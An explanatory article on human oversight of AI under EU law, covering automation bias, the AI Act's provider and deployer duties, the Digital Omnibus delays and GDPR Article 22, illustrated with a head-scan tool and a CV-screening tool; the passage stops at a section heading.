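# Human oversight requirements in AI regulation and whether human involvement is adequate

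## What is human oversight of AI, and why do laws require it?

In human oversight of AI, assigned people monitor an AI system and can intervene to reduce its risks. The European Union's AI Act requires this for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, and other jurisdictions have comparable rules. The idea is older than AI. Psychologists and engineers spent decades studying people who monitor automatic machinery, and many of their findings were discouraging.

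Suppose a patient arrives in an emergency department after a fall. A scanner images the patient's head, and a program marks a region that may be a fresh bleed and attaches a probability. A radiologist then looks at the images and the mark and writes the diagnosis. Such tools are increasingly part of routine work, according to *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026). Monitoring means comparing the program's output with the images. Intervention means acting on what the comparison shows, by correcting the report, calling a colleague or switching the tool off. An override is an intervention in which the radiologist disregards, changes or reverses the program's output. The overseer is the person the hospital assigns to this work.

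Both AI and radiologists make mistakes in this setting. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study across several hospitals, found that the AI missed 45 bleeds, all of which radiologists diagnosed, and that radiologists missed 12, all of which the AI detected. The AI also raised false alarms on 12.65% of the scans without a bleed, compared with 0.17% for the radiologists. Because the radiologists had AI assistance, some of their 12 misses may have been correct AI flags that they wrongly overrode. A good overseer here has to reject many false alarms while still acting on the correct ones.

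### In the loop, on the loop, in command

In a footnote to *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the European Commission, the EU's executive, defined three existing terms for a person's position in relation to an AI system. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle, which the Commission thought "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. A human on the loop can intervene during the system's design and monitors its operation. A human in command oversees the system's whole activity, including its economic and social effects, and decides whether and when to use it. The radiologist who must sign each report is in the loop. A radiologist who watched the program clear normal scans by itself and could pull cases back would be on the loop. A hospital board that decides not to buy the tool is in command.

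Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the image of a loop hides the difference that matters, which is causal. On their account, a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. They call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. They call this role corrective and compare it to a switch. The two roles can be told apart by what happens if the person does nothing, because no decision is made when the role is constitutive, but the decision goes ahead when it is corrective. An older scale of automation levels puts "the computer acts if the human approves" one step below "the human has a limited time to veto", but Baum and Laux consider this a difference in kind rather than a small increase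 in the machine's authority.

They also argue that a well-made switch may protect people better than a gate. A gate guarantees only that somebody acted, so a clerk who clicks "approve" on every case without really examining it satisfies the requirement. This practice is called rubber-stamping. They define an overseer more strictly, as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. A person who has to act for the process to run is also part of that process, and so has less independence in judging it. A corrective overseer doesn't need to catch each decision as it happens. For example, nobody can correct a car's emergency braking in the moment, but a person can set its sensitivity beforehand, inspect the records and adjust it.

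This argument rests on definitions rather than measurements, and it compares a good switch with a bad gate. A bad switch would probably do worse than a good gate, since an inattentive person at a switch lets everything through. The safer conclusion is that a person's presence in the decision process is not evidence of protection.

One person often has to fill both roles, as the radiologist does. In such cases, Baum and Laux recommend a second, independent overseer higher in the organisation, and software that shows where the first person's judgment disagrees with independent benchmarks.

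### A working definition

In the summer of 2025, specialists in AI, psychology, philosophy and law spent a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, trying to agree on what oversight is. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) reports on the discussions, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents the resulting framework. The framework defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should.

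Because the definition requires oversight to be "deliberate", an organisation has to assign and train the overseer, and a colleague who happens to notice a mistake does not count. The definition also allows several people or organisations to share oversight. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so an overseer who follows every procedure but reduces neither is ineffective.

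Gaube and colleagues apply the framework to head scans. In their main example, the radiologist who reads the scan is a user of the AI tool, and the overseers are a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for drift, meaning a change in the tool's performance over time. Elsewhere, though, they count a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report as doing real-time oversight, so the label evidently depends on the job being done, whoever does it. They distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which developers look at many cases together and retrain or redesign the system, and from compliance oversight, in which officers enforce legal and contractual duties.

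The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a narrower view. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) focuses on real-time oversight because a person can then still step in before an output takes effect.

How much should oversight achieve? Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of ambition, each harder than the one before:

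- **Handover.** A person takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. If the scan program crashes, the radiologist reads the images alone. This requires enough awareness of the situation to pick up the task safely.
- **Error detection.** A person notices inadequate output from a system that seems to be working, and decides whether to override it. The 45 bleeds that the AI missed belong here.
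- **Synergy.** A person corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, up to the point where the two together do better than either would separately.

Only synergy fully accounts for the harm that overseers themselves cause. A radiologist who overrode every output would correct all of the program's errors but also discard every bleed it had correctly found. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* puts the potential combined detection of bleeds on head scans at 99.7–100%, but that figure adds together the AI's and the radiologists' findings and assumes that someone resolves each disagreement correctly. A second human reader can also provide some of this improvement. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, which covered 3,902 examinations, the algorithms flagged 24 bleeds that a first radiologist had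 missed, and a second radiologist found 16 of those.

### Three reasons to require it

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, draw three justifications for oversight from the literature. They ask for rather different overseers.

The most familiar reason is that people can correct errors and bias. For instance, police officers review AI analyses of airline passenger data before deciding whom to investigate at the border, partly in the hope that they will counterbalance the system's bias. An overseer needs time, enough knowledge to challenge the output, and information that does not come from the system. To correct bias, somebody also has to see the pattern over many cases and know which groups the system affects, because a single refusal or search seldom looks discriminatory by itself.

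Another reason is accountability. An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can make it compensate a victim, and the prospect of liability does not deter it. Naming a human overseer means that somebody can be held answerable, but this is fair only if the overseer has real authority to change the result. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent, and Corrêa and colleagues worry about the burden on appointed overseers, whom they call "the last and weakest link" in the chain. The EDPS gives an example from 2020, when Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

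A person can also be accountable for a decision without correcting any errors in it. For example, a hospital can have a named person sign every report and be liable for it, even if that person never catches a mistake.

The last reason is that a person can treat someone as an individual. Corrêa and colleagues imagine a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns that the student has a learning disability or cares for siblings at home, and then extends deadlines or changes the form of assessment. To do this, an overseer must be able to hear from the person affected and have discretion to depart from the standard rule. But an official could also use that discretion out of prejudice, and the EDPS quotes a warning by Crootof and colleagues that human bias can undermine the consistency of an algorithm.

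The right overseer depends on the purpose of oversight. A radiologist checking for a bleed needs skill and time but little knowledge of the patient's life, whereas a benefits officer may need to know about the applicant's life most of all. Corrêa and colleagues note that the AI Act's stated purpose for oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They conclude that the Act only partly provides for any of the three.

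### Automation bias

All three reasons depend on the overseer's judgment being at least partly independent of the system. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, can undermine that independence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms, in which people overlook problems that the system fails to flag or act on its wrong advice. For example, a radiologist can miss a bleed because the program didn't mark it, or report a calcified spot as blood because the program marked it.

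An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how strong the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers simulated the product and made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a clinic. The more useful finding is that experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

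The bias arises partly because people take mental shortcuts or believe that the system is more likely to be right than they are. The EDPS adds that operators may hesitate to override the system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right.

Better systems may not reduce these errors. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), reported that people made significantly more of them with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. People can also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, and reject output they should have used.

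### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people the work they do worst. She was writing mainly about industrial plants. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operators keep the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and they also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

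Taking over manual control is hard because skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may no longer be good at it. Operators also need time to understand what a plant is doing. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency leaves no time for this. Something has probably gone wrong when the operator has to take over, so the task requires more skill than usual.

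Monitoring is difficult to sustain. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a mostly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but someone must then notice if the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

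Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the operator cannot check in real time whether the computer is applying its rules correctly, because it works faster and weighs more factors than a person can follow. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Yet the company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator. If human judgment was inadequate for the task, Bainbridge wrote, the person monitoring the computer has "an impossible task". The most successful systems may also need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

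Bainbridge offered remedies, including a period of hands-on control in each shift, practice on simulators, and automatic shutdown where that is cheap and simple. Some failures happen too fast for any person to respond. If no reliable automatic response to them exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built.

Much of this argument does not yet apply to the radiologist. Someone who reads every scan keeps the skill, and radiologists are still far better than the program at recognising a scan without a bleed. The argument will apply if the hospital lets the program clear normal scans and asks the radiologist only to monitor it, and it becomes stronger as the program improves. This is a problem for the case for corrective oversight, because the radiologist would then be in the position Bainbridge described. Baum and Laux cite her paper and accept that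 moving a person from in the loop to on the loop may make effective oversight more difficult.

### From the cockpit to the statute book

At Dagstuhl, the human factors group described the problems of overseeing AI as "old human factors wine in a new bottle". Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it in software that supports clinical decisions. Meanwhile, lawyers and ethicists were arguing over how much control people must keep over autonomous weapons.

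The EU first took up human oversight as a non-binding ethical principle. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), from an expert group, lists seven requirements, the first of which is human agency and oversight. When the Commission endorsed the guidelines, it said that the less oversight a person can exercise over an AI system, the more testing and stricter governance the system needs.

Organisations then tried out the guidelines until December 2019. The Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports that their feedback showed existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover human oversight. The Commission proposed an AI Act in April 2021. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) explains that Article 14 of the proposal required designers to build high-risk systems so that people could effectively oversee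 them while in use. The EU kept that article in the final Act, under which overseers are expected to remain aware of automation bias.

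## What does the EU AI Act require, and of whom?

The AI Act divides human oversight of high-risk AI systems between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. It must design the system so that people can oversee it. A deployer uses the system under its own authority in the course of its work, and must assign suitable people to oversee it. Both duties are law, but neither applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), an amending law published in July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

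The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software that screens job applications among the high-risk uses. The legal basis is Annex III of the Act, a list of sensitive uses that includes systems intended to "analyse and filter job applications" and to evaluate candidates.

Suppose a software company sells such a tool to a supermarket chain, which receives 600 applications for a store manager's job. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) describes how these tools typically work. The software extracts information from each CV and from the job description, and encodes both as lists of numbers. It then ranks applicants, either by how closely their numbers match those of the job or by using a large language model's recommendations. A recruiter reviews a shortlist of, say, 30 people and makes the final decision. The software company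 is the provider, the chain is the deployer, and the recruiter is the overseer.

An employer can also become a provider unintentionally. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. If the chain used a general-purpose chatbot to rank the applications instead of buying a special tool, it would probably take on a provider's duties as well as its own. The chatbot's developer would not have to help the chain comply if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

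### What the software company must build

*Article 14*, as officially published online by the European Commission, has five paragraphs. The first keeps the 2021 proposal's requirement to design high-risk systems for effective oversight, and it expressly covers their interfaces. If the CV tool displays only the top 30 names, nobody oversees the rejection of the other 570 applicants, where most unfair rejections will be. To comply with the first paragraph, the software company probably has to let the recruiter open any low-ranked application and see why the tool ranked it low.

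Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks, both in intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. For example, a busy recruiter might automatically reject everyone below a certain score when the company meant the score only as a sorting aid. The paragraph adds that oversight matters especially where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. So the company can't sell a badly tested tool and rely on recruiters to catch its mistakes.

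The third paragraph requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The company can build measures into the product where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it could make the tool hide each score until the recruiter has read the CV, or specify that a second recruiter reread 50 random rejections every month. Either way, the company has to work out the measures before it sells the tool.

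The fourth paragraph lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do. The table illustrates each one for the CV tool, but the specific measures it shows are not in the Act.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What the software company could build | What the supermarket chain could organise |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation | Error rates for different kinds of CV, a warning when the tool cannot read a file, access to rejected applications | Time to read a random sample of rejections |
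| Remain aware of automation bias | A reminder of the bias, scores that stay hidden until the recruiter has read the CV | Practice on cases with known errors, a manageable caseload |
| Interpret the output correctly | A plain account of what a score of 72 measures and what raised or lowered it | Training that a score is not a probability of doing well in the job |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A control that moves any applicant onto the shortlist | A rule that recruiters need no manager's permission to override |
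| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A stop control that also holds back pending rejection emails | A named person who may use it, and a manual procedure for the remaining applications |

The requirement of a "safe state" fits machinery better than software that ranks people. For the CV tool, it can hardly require more than ensuring that stopping the system doesn't leave applicants with unreviewed rejections. The automation bias provision fits the tool closely because it applies in particular to systems that give people recommendations for their decisions.

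The fifth paragraph of Article 14 covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera footage with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only place where Article 14 sets a number of overseers or a procedure for them to follow. It does not affect the supermarket chain, so a recruiter there may work alone.

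The two-person check also has a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in those settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception removes the check from some of the cases where people might need it most. Article 26 partly makes up for this when police identify people from recorded material. They generally need authorisation within 48 hours from a court or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding, but not for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts. They also may not use the system's output as the sole basis for a decision that has adverse legal effects on a person.

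### What "effectively", "enabled" and "proportionate" leave open

The Act doesn't define effective oversight or set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. "Effective" can be read in at least two ways. On a modest reading, people can effectively oversee a system if a competent, attentive person could find its errors. On a demanding reading, the actual overseers must reduce harm under their actual working conditions.

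The two readings can give opposite results for the same tool. Suppose the CV tool wrongly marks down people with career breaks, and 20 of them are among the 570 rejected applicants. A recruiter given an afternoon could find them with the search function, so the tool passes on the modest reading. But if recruiters get 40 minutes for the whole vacancy and never find any of them, it fails on the demanding reading. The wording of the first paragraph ("can be effectively overseen") supports the modest reading, while the aim in the second paragraph supports the demanding one.

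*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that Article 14 makes effectiveness the legal standard, and that this standard becomes meaningless if nobody assesses whether the oversight measures achieved their goal. This demanding reading seems right given the article's purpose, but no court has ruled on it.

"Enabled" is weaker than "ensured". The software company has to make it possible for the recruiter to understand, interpret and override the system, but the text does not obviously make the company responsible if the recruiter then ignores every explanation. Still, an override control that takes six menus to reach, or an explanation that only an engineer could follow, doesn't enable a recruiter to do much.

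The five abilities also apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives the provider some discretion to scale them down. The software company might argue that explaining all 600 scores is disproportionate and explain only the 30 on the shortlist. The rejected applicants, who have the most to lose, would then have the least protection. A regulator could reasonably object, because the third paragraph ties proportionality to risk and not only to cost. But the objection would probably come late, because providers of recruitment tools carry out their own conformity assessment, the check that a product must pass before sale, without an outside body. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor. A national authority may therefore be the first independent body to judge whether the CV tool's oversight features are proportionate, after thousands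 of people have applied for jobs through it.

### What the employer must organise

Providers inform deployers mainly through the instructions for use. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that may create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe the oversight measures from Article 14, including any technical features that help deployers interpret the output.

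The software company may not know enough to write good instructions. Many CV tools rely on a general-purpose language model from another firm, and Punzi and colleagues argue that missing information about that model can prevent a provider from showing that its own system complies. The employer may then struggle to maintain meaningful oversight of a tool that even its seller only partly understands. The Omnibus partly addresses this. Under the amended Article 25, the software company and the model's supplier must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and help the company needs to comply, and authorities can now fine either of them for a breach.

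The European Commission's *Article 26*, which the Omnibus left unchanged, sets out the deployer's own duties. The supermarket chain must take appropriate technical and organisational measures to use the tool according to its instructions, and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

A temporary worker who has never hired anyone and doesn't know what the scores measure lacks the required competence and training. A junior recruiter may be able to see that a good applicant is missing from the shortlist, but lacks the required authority if they can't add one. Support presumably includes time, though Article 26 doesn't mention time or set a maximum caseload. The deployer remains free to organise its own staff and resources when implementing the measures the provider has indicated.

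The chain must keep monitoring the tool for as long as it uses it. If the chain has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay, and stop using the tool in the meantime. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

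The chain must also keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them. Their usefulness depends on what the software company designs the tool to record. If the tool records rankings but leaves out overrides or the time a recruiter spent on each file, the logs will contain very little about the quality of oversight.

An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers of systems listed in Annex III must also tell people when they use the system to make, or help make, decisions about them, so the chain has to inform its 600 applicants. The amended Act, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the changes marked, expressly allows member states to keep or introduce rules that protect workers better when employers use AI.

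Employers may not realise how much of this falls to them. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written by a consultant who helps companies prepare for the Act, lists the belief that compliance is "the vendor's job" among the most common problems. This is one practitioner's experience rather than a survey finding, but the mistake is easy to make because most of the Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems apply to providers.

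Article 27 requires three kinds of deployer to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system: public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system and how often, whom it will affect, which risks those people face, how human oversight will work, and what they will do if the risks materialise. A public hospital that screened applicants with the CV tool would have to do the assessment, but the supermarket chain would not, even though its applicants face much the same risks.

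The Omnibus kept the assessment but reduced the work it requires. Deployers can now refer to or copy relevant sections of an existing data protection impact assessment. The AI Office, the Commission body that helps enforce the Act, must produce a questionnaire template.

### Fines

Providers that breach Article 14 and deployers that breach Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and the Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger firms called small mid-caps. A supermarket chain with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, while a small software company with a turnover of €4 million could be fined at most €120,000. If a weak interface and an excessive caseload together cause unfair rejections, the company that designed the interface may therefore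 face a much smaller fine than the one that set the caseload.

The list of provisions that carry this fine omits Article 27, so penalties for a missing impact assessment are left largely to national law. Each member state also decides how far authorities may fine public bodies. National authorities supervise most systems. With some exceptions, the AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, such as a recruitment tool that a large AI developer bases on its own model and sells.

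### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

Article 14 mentions automation bias, the only psychological bias named in the Act. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, it is the first provision of EU law to explicitly mention a cognitive bias. The reference was already in the Commission's original proposal, and the legislative history contains little explanation for it. The European Parliament had cited experiments on over-reliance in an opinion, but the final Act doesn't mention them.

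Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that the Act requires too little. The provider must enable overseers "to remain aware" of the bias, but that phrase doesn't require anyone to reduce it. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify. For the CV tool, the software company might add only a pop-up that warns recruiters not to over-rely on scores. The focus on awareness also leaves out measures that work in other ways. For example, a smaller caseload can make a recruiter less likely to accept the ranking unexamined, without making the recruiter more aware of the bias.

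Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act places the duty on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the two parties that should have it. Psychologists have linked automation bias to interface design and the presentation of information, but also to tiredness, personality, training, workload, task difficulty, the social environment and accountability for the outcome. The software company controls the interface and the instructions, while the supermarket chain controls most of the other factors and employs the people among whom the bias occurs. Yet Article 14 gives the duty on awareness to providers, and Article 26 doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier attribute this to the Act's origins in product safety law, which focuses on whoever makes the product.

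The rule could also lead a cautious software provider to encourage recruiters to override too often, because the Act addresses the risk of accepting a wrong output but not the risk of rejecting a correct one. That would harm the chain and the applicants, since a recruiter who habitually overrides good rankings can also treat people unfairly.

The complaint about awareness is weaker than it first appears if Articles 14 and 26 are read together. Awareness is one of five abilities listed in Article 14(4), and all five serve the duty in Article 14(1) to design for effective oversight. Suppose the tool's interface shows a large green tick beside high scores and hides everything else, and recruiters follow it blindly. A pop-up about automation bias would satisfy the wording of Article 14(4), but the tool would still arguably breach Article 14(1). Laux and Ruschemeier themselves favour reading Article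 14 as requiring measures that actually reduce the bias.

The complaint about misplaced responsibility also has a partial answer, which runs through the instructions for use:

1. Article 14 requires the software company to identify any oversight measures that it leaves to the deployer. These could include a limit on how many applications one recruiter reviews in a day.
2. Article 13 requires the company to describe those measures in the instructions.
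3. Article 26 requires the chain to take steps to follow the instructions, and to give its recruiters the necessary training and support.

On this reading, the law can cover the workload and training that the provider doesn't control. Laux and Ruschemeier reach a similar conclusion. They argue that what counts as "necessary" training and support in Article 26 depends on the purpose of Article 14, so deployers must also enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, as far as deployers control its causes. Laux and Ruschemeier reasonably call this reading plausible, but it is inferred from two provisions, and a deployer facing a fine would contest it.

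This chain of duties is weakest at its first step, the software company's instructions. The company has a commercial reason to keep them vague, because a tool is easier to sell if recruiters need only "exercise appropriate judgment". If the instructions required ten minutes of human reading per CV, 600 applications would take 100 hours, and much of the reason for buying the tool would disappear. The company can also truthfully say that it doesn't know how each customer organises its hiring. If the instructions are vague, the employer's duty depends on the word "necessary", and no official guidance yet explains how much training or support that means.

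Proving a breach would also be difficult. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely shows that a bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that authorities and courts would have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the recruiters had learned about the bias and check the time stamps on their decisions. Records showing that a recruiter approved 30 names in 40 seconds would be strong evidence, but in many cases the records would be less clear.

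There may also be no agreed right answer to compare the overseer's decision with. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from hiring. A provider states that its tool is fair if the selection rate for every group is at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The tool then selects 30% of women and 40% of men. Since 30 is 75% of 40, it fails the provider's test. But if ten women and ten men applied, the tool picked three women and four men, and the difference is one person. An overseer could reasonably let that shortlist stand. With a thousand applicants of each sex, the same percentages would mean a difference of 100 people, which would be much harder to dismiss. The overseer isn't bound by the provider's test in either case, because Article 14 aims to protect fundamental rights, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed statistical thresholds. If the overseer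 accepted the smaller shortlist, it would be hard to prove afterwards that they had deferred to the machine rather than made a defensible judgment.

The criticism therefore holds in a narrower form. The Act can reasonably be read as requiring both parties to address automation bias, but neither article expressly requires anyone to test whether overseers catch the system's errors. Without such a test, a diligent employer and a negligent one can have nearly identical paperwork. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. They think testing each oversight arrangement for the bias could be a gold standard, but doubt that lawmakers will want to impose the cost.

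### After the Digital Omnibus

The duties on high-risk systems, including those in Articles 13, 14, 26 and 27, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amended Article 113, as printed in the Official Journal of the European Union, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, exam scoring or credit scoring. The date is 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of them, as the head-scan program in a hospital would normally be.

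The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance more expensive than planned. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission had proposed to start the countdown to the duties only once it had confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, preferred fixed dates. Fixed dates give companies certainty, but the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

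Some high-risk systems will remain exempt after the relevant date. If a provider lawfully places at least one unit of a system on the EU market before then, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The exemption also covers deployers, so the supermarket chain could buy a CV tool in 2028 that first went on sale in November 2027 and have no oversight duties under Article 26. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but private employers have no such deadline. The effect of the exemption will depend on what counts as a significant change. Vendors update recruitment software often, especially when it relies on another firm's language model, so many older tools may lose the exemption fairly soon.

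The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements, including those on oversight, for some regulated products where the product's own safety legislation already gives equivalent or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Machinery no longer falls under the main regime, and the Commission must instead write corresponding AI requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

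A change to the AI literacy duty in Article 4 already affects overseers. The duty has applied since February 2025 to providers and deployers of all AI systems, whether or not they are high-risk. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have only had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The EU says the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

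This weakens the general literacy duty, but Article 26 still requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence and training. Once Article 26 applies, the supermarket chain will not be able to justify assigning oversight to an untrained recruiter by saying that it offered an optional course. Until then, the literacy duty is the only training requirement that the Act imposes on the chain.

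In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which explain with examples which systems are high-risk. The compliance firm Secure Privacy reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) that the Commission extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July, and promised a final version by the end of 2026. Classification is important because every duty described above depends on it, and a provider can sometimes conclude for itself that a listed use is not high-risk. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk.

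The draft does not explain what effective oversight requires. Its opening part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), leaves that to later guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. The Omnibus extended those later guidelines to cover Article 26, so they could eventually settle how much training, time and support an overseer needs. The classification guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court is unlikely to rule on what Articles 14 and 26 require of a CV tool until some time after December 2027.

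## When does a person's part in a decision count in law?

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act require companies to have a person oversee a system. Other laws cover a decision only if no person took a meaningful part in it, so an employer may avoid them by adding a reviewer. Whether this works depends largely on how much the reviewer has to do.

The supermarket chain's CV tool proposes 200 rejections, and a manager approves all of them in an hour, or 18 seconds per applicant. The manager is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, but that does little to establish whether the manager's part in the decisions counts in law. EU, UK and American rules all require more than a click, but they differ in what they require and in what happens when the person's involvement falls short.

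### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the examples of an online credit application being refused automatically and online recruiting without any human intervention. Article 22 is worded as a right, but the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats it as a general prohibition, so a company can breach it even if nobody objects.

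The CJEU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) sets out three exceptions. A company may take a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must also contain suitable safeguards.

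Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, explains that human review before a decision is made takes that decision outside Article 22, while review afterwards is a safeguard for a decision that falls inside it. If the manager's approvals count as meaningful, the rejected applicants lose Article 22's prohibition and safeguards. They probably also lose the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the GDPR guarantees "at least" for decisions under Article 22. They keep the GDPR's other protections, including the right to see their own data.

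Under joint guidelines first issued by the EU's data protection authorities in 2017, a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". For a person's involvement to count, they must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply automated profiles to people without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

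Meaningful human review can allow the Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst) to use automated risk selection without a specific law. The Dutch data protection authority accepted such use in an opinion on Article 22, on the condition that officials examine the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). According to a parliamentary answer published by the lower house, this holds only if the selection merely helps officials decide whether to make enquiries, and any consequences for the taxpayer follow after meaningful human review (Tweede Kamer, 2025). Yet the regulator also told the tax administration that meaningful review did not always follow a selection, or that the administration had not yet been able to show that it did.

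In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22. The new text would list the conditions under which companies may make solely automated decisions, and would let them rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The proposal is in a bill on data law, separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which did not change Article 22. The rewrite would make full automation easier to justify, so companies might have less reason to add a token reviewer. But it doesn't define meaningful involvement, so the dispute over what a reviewer has to do would continue.

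### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

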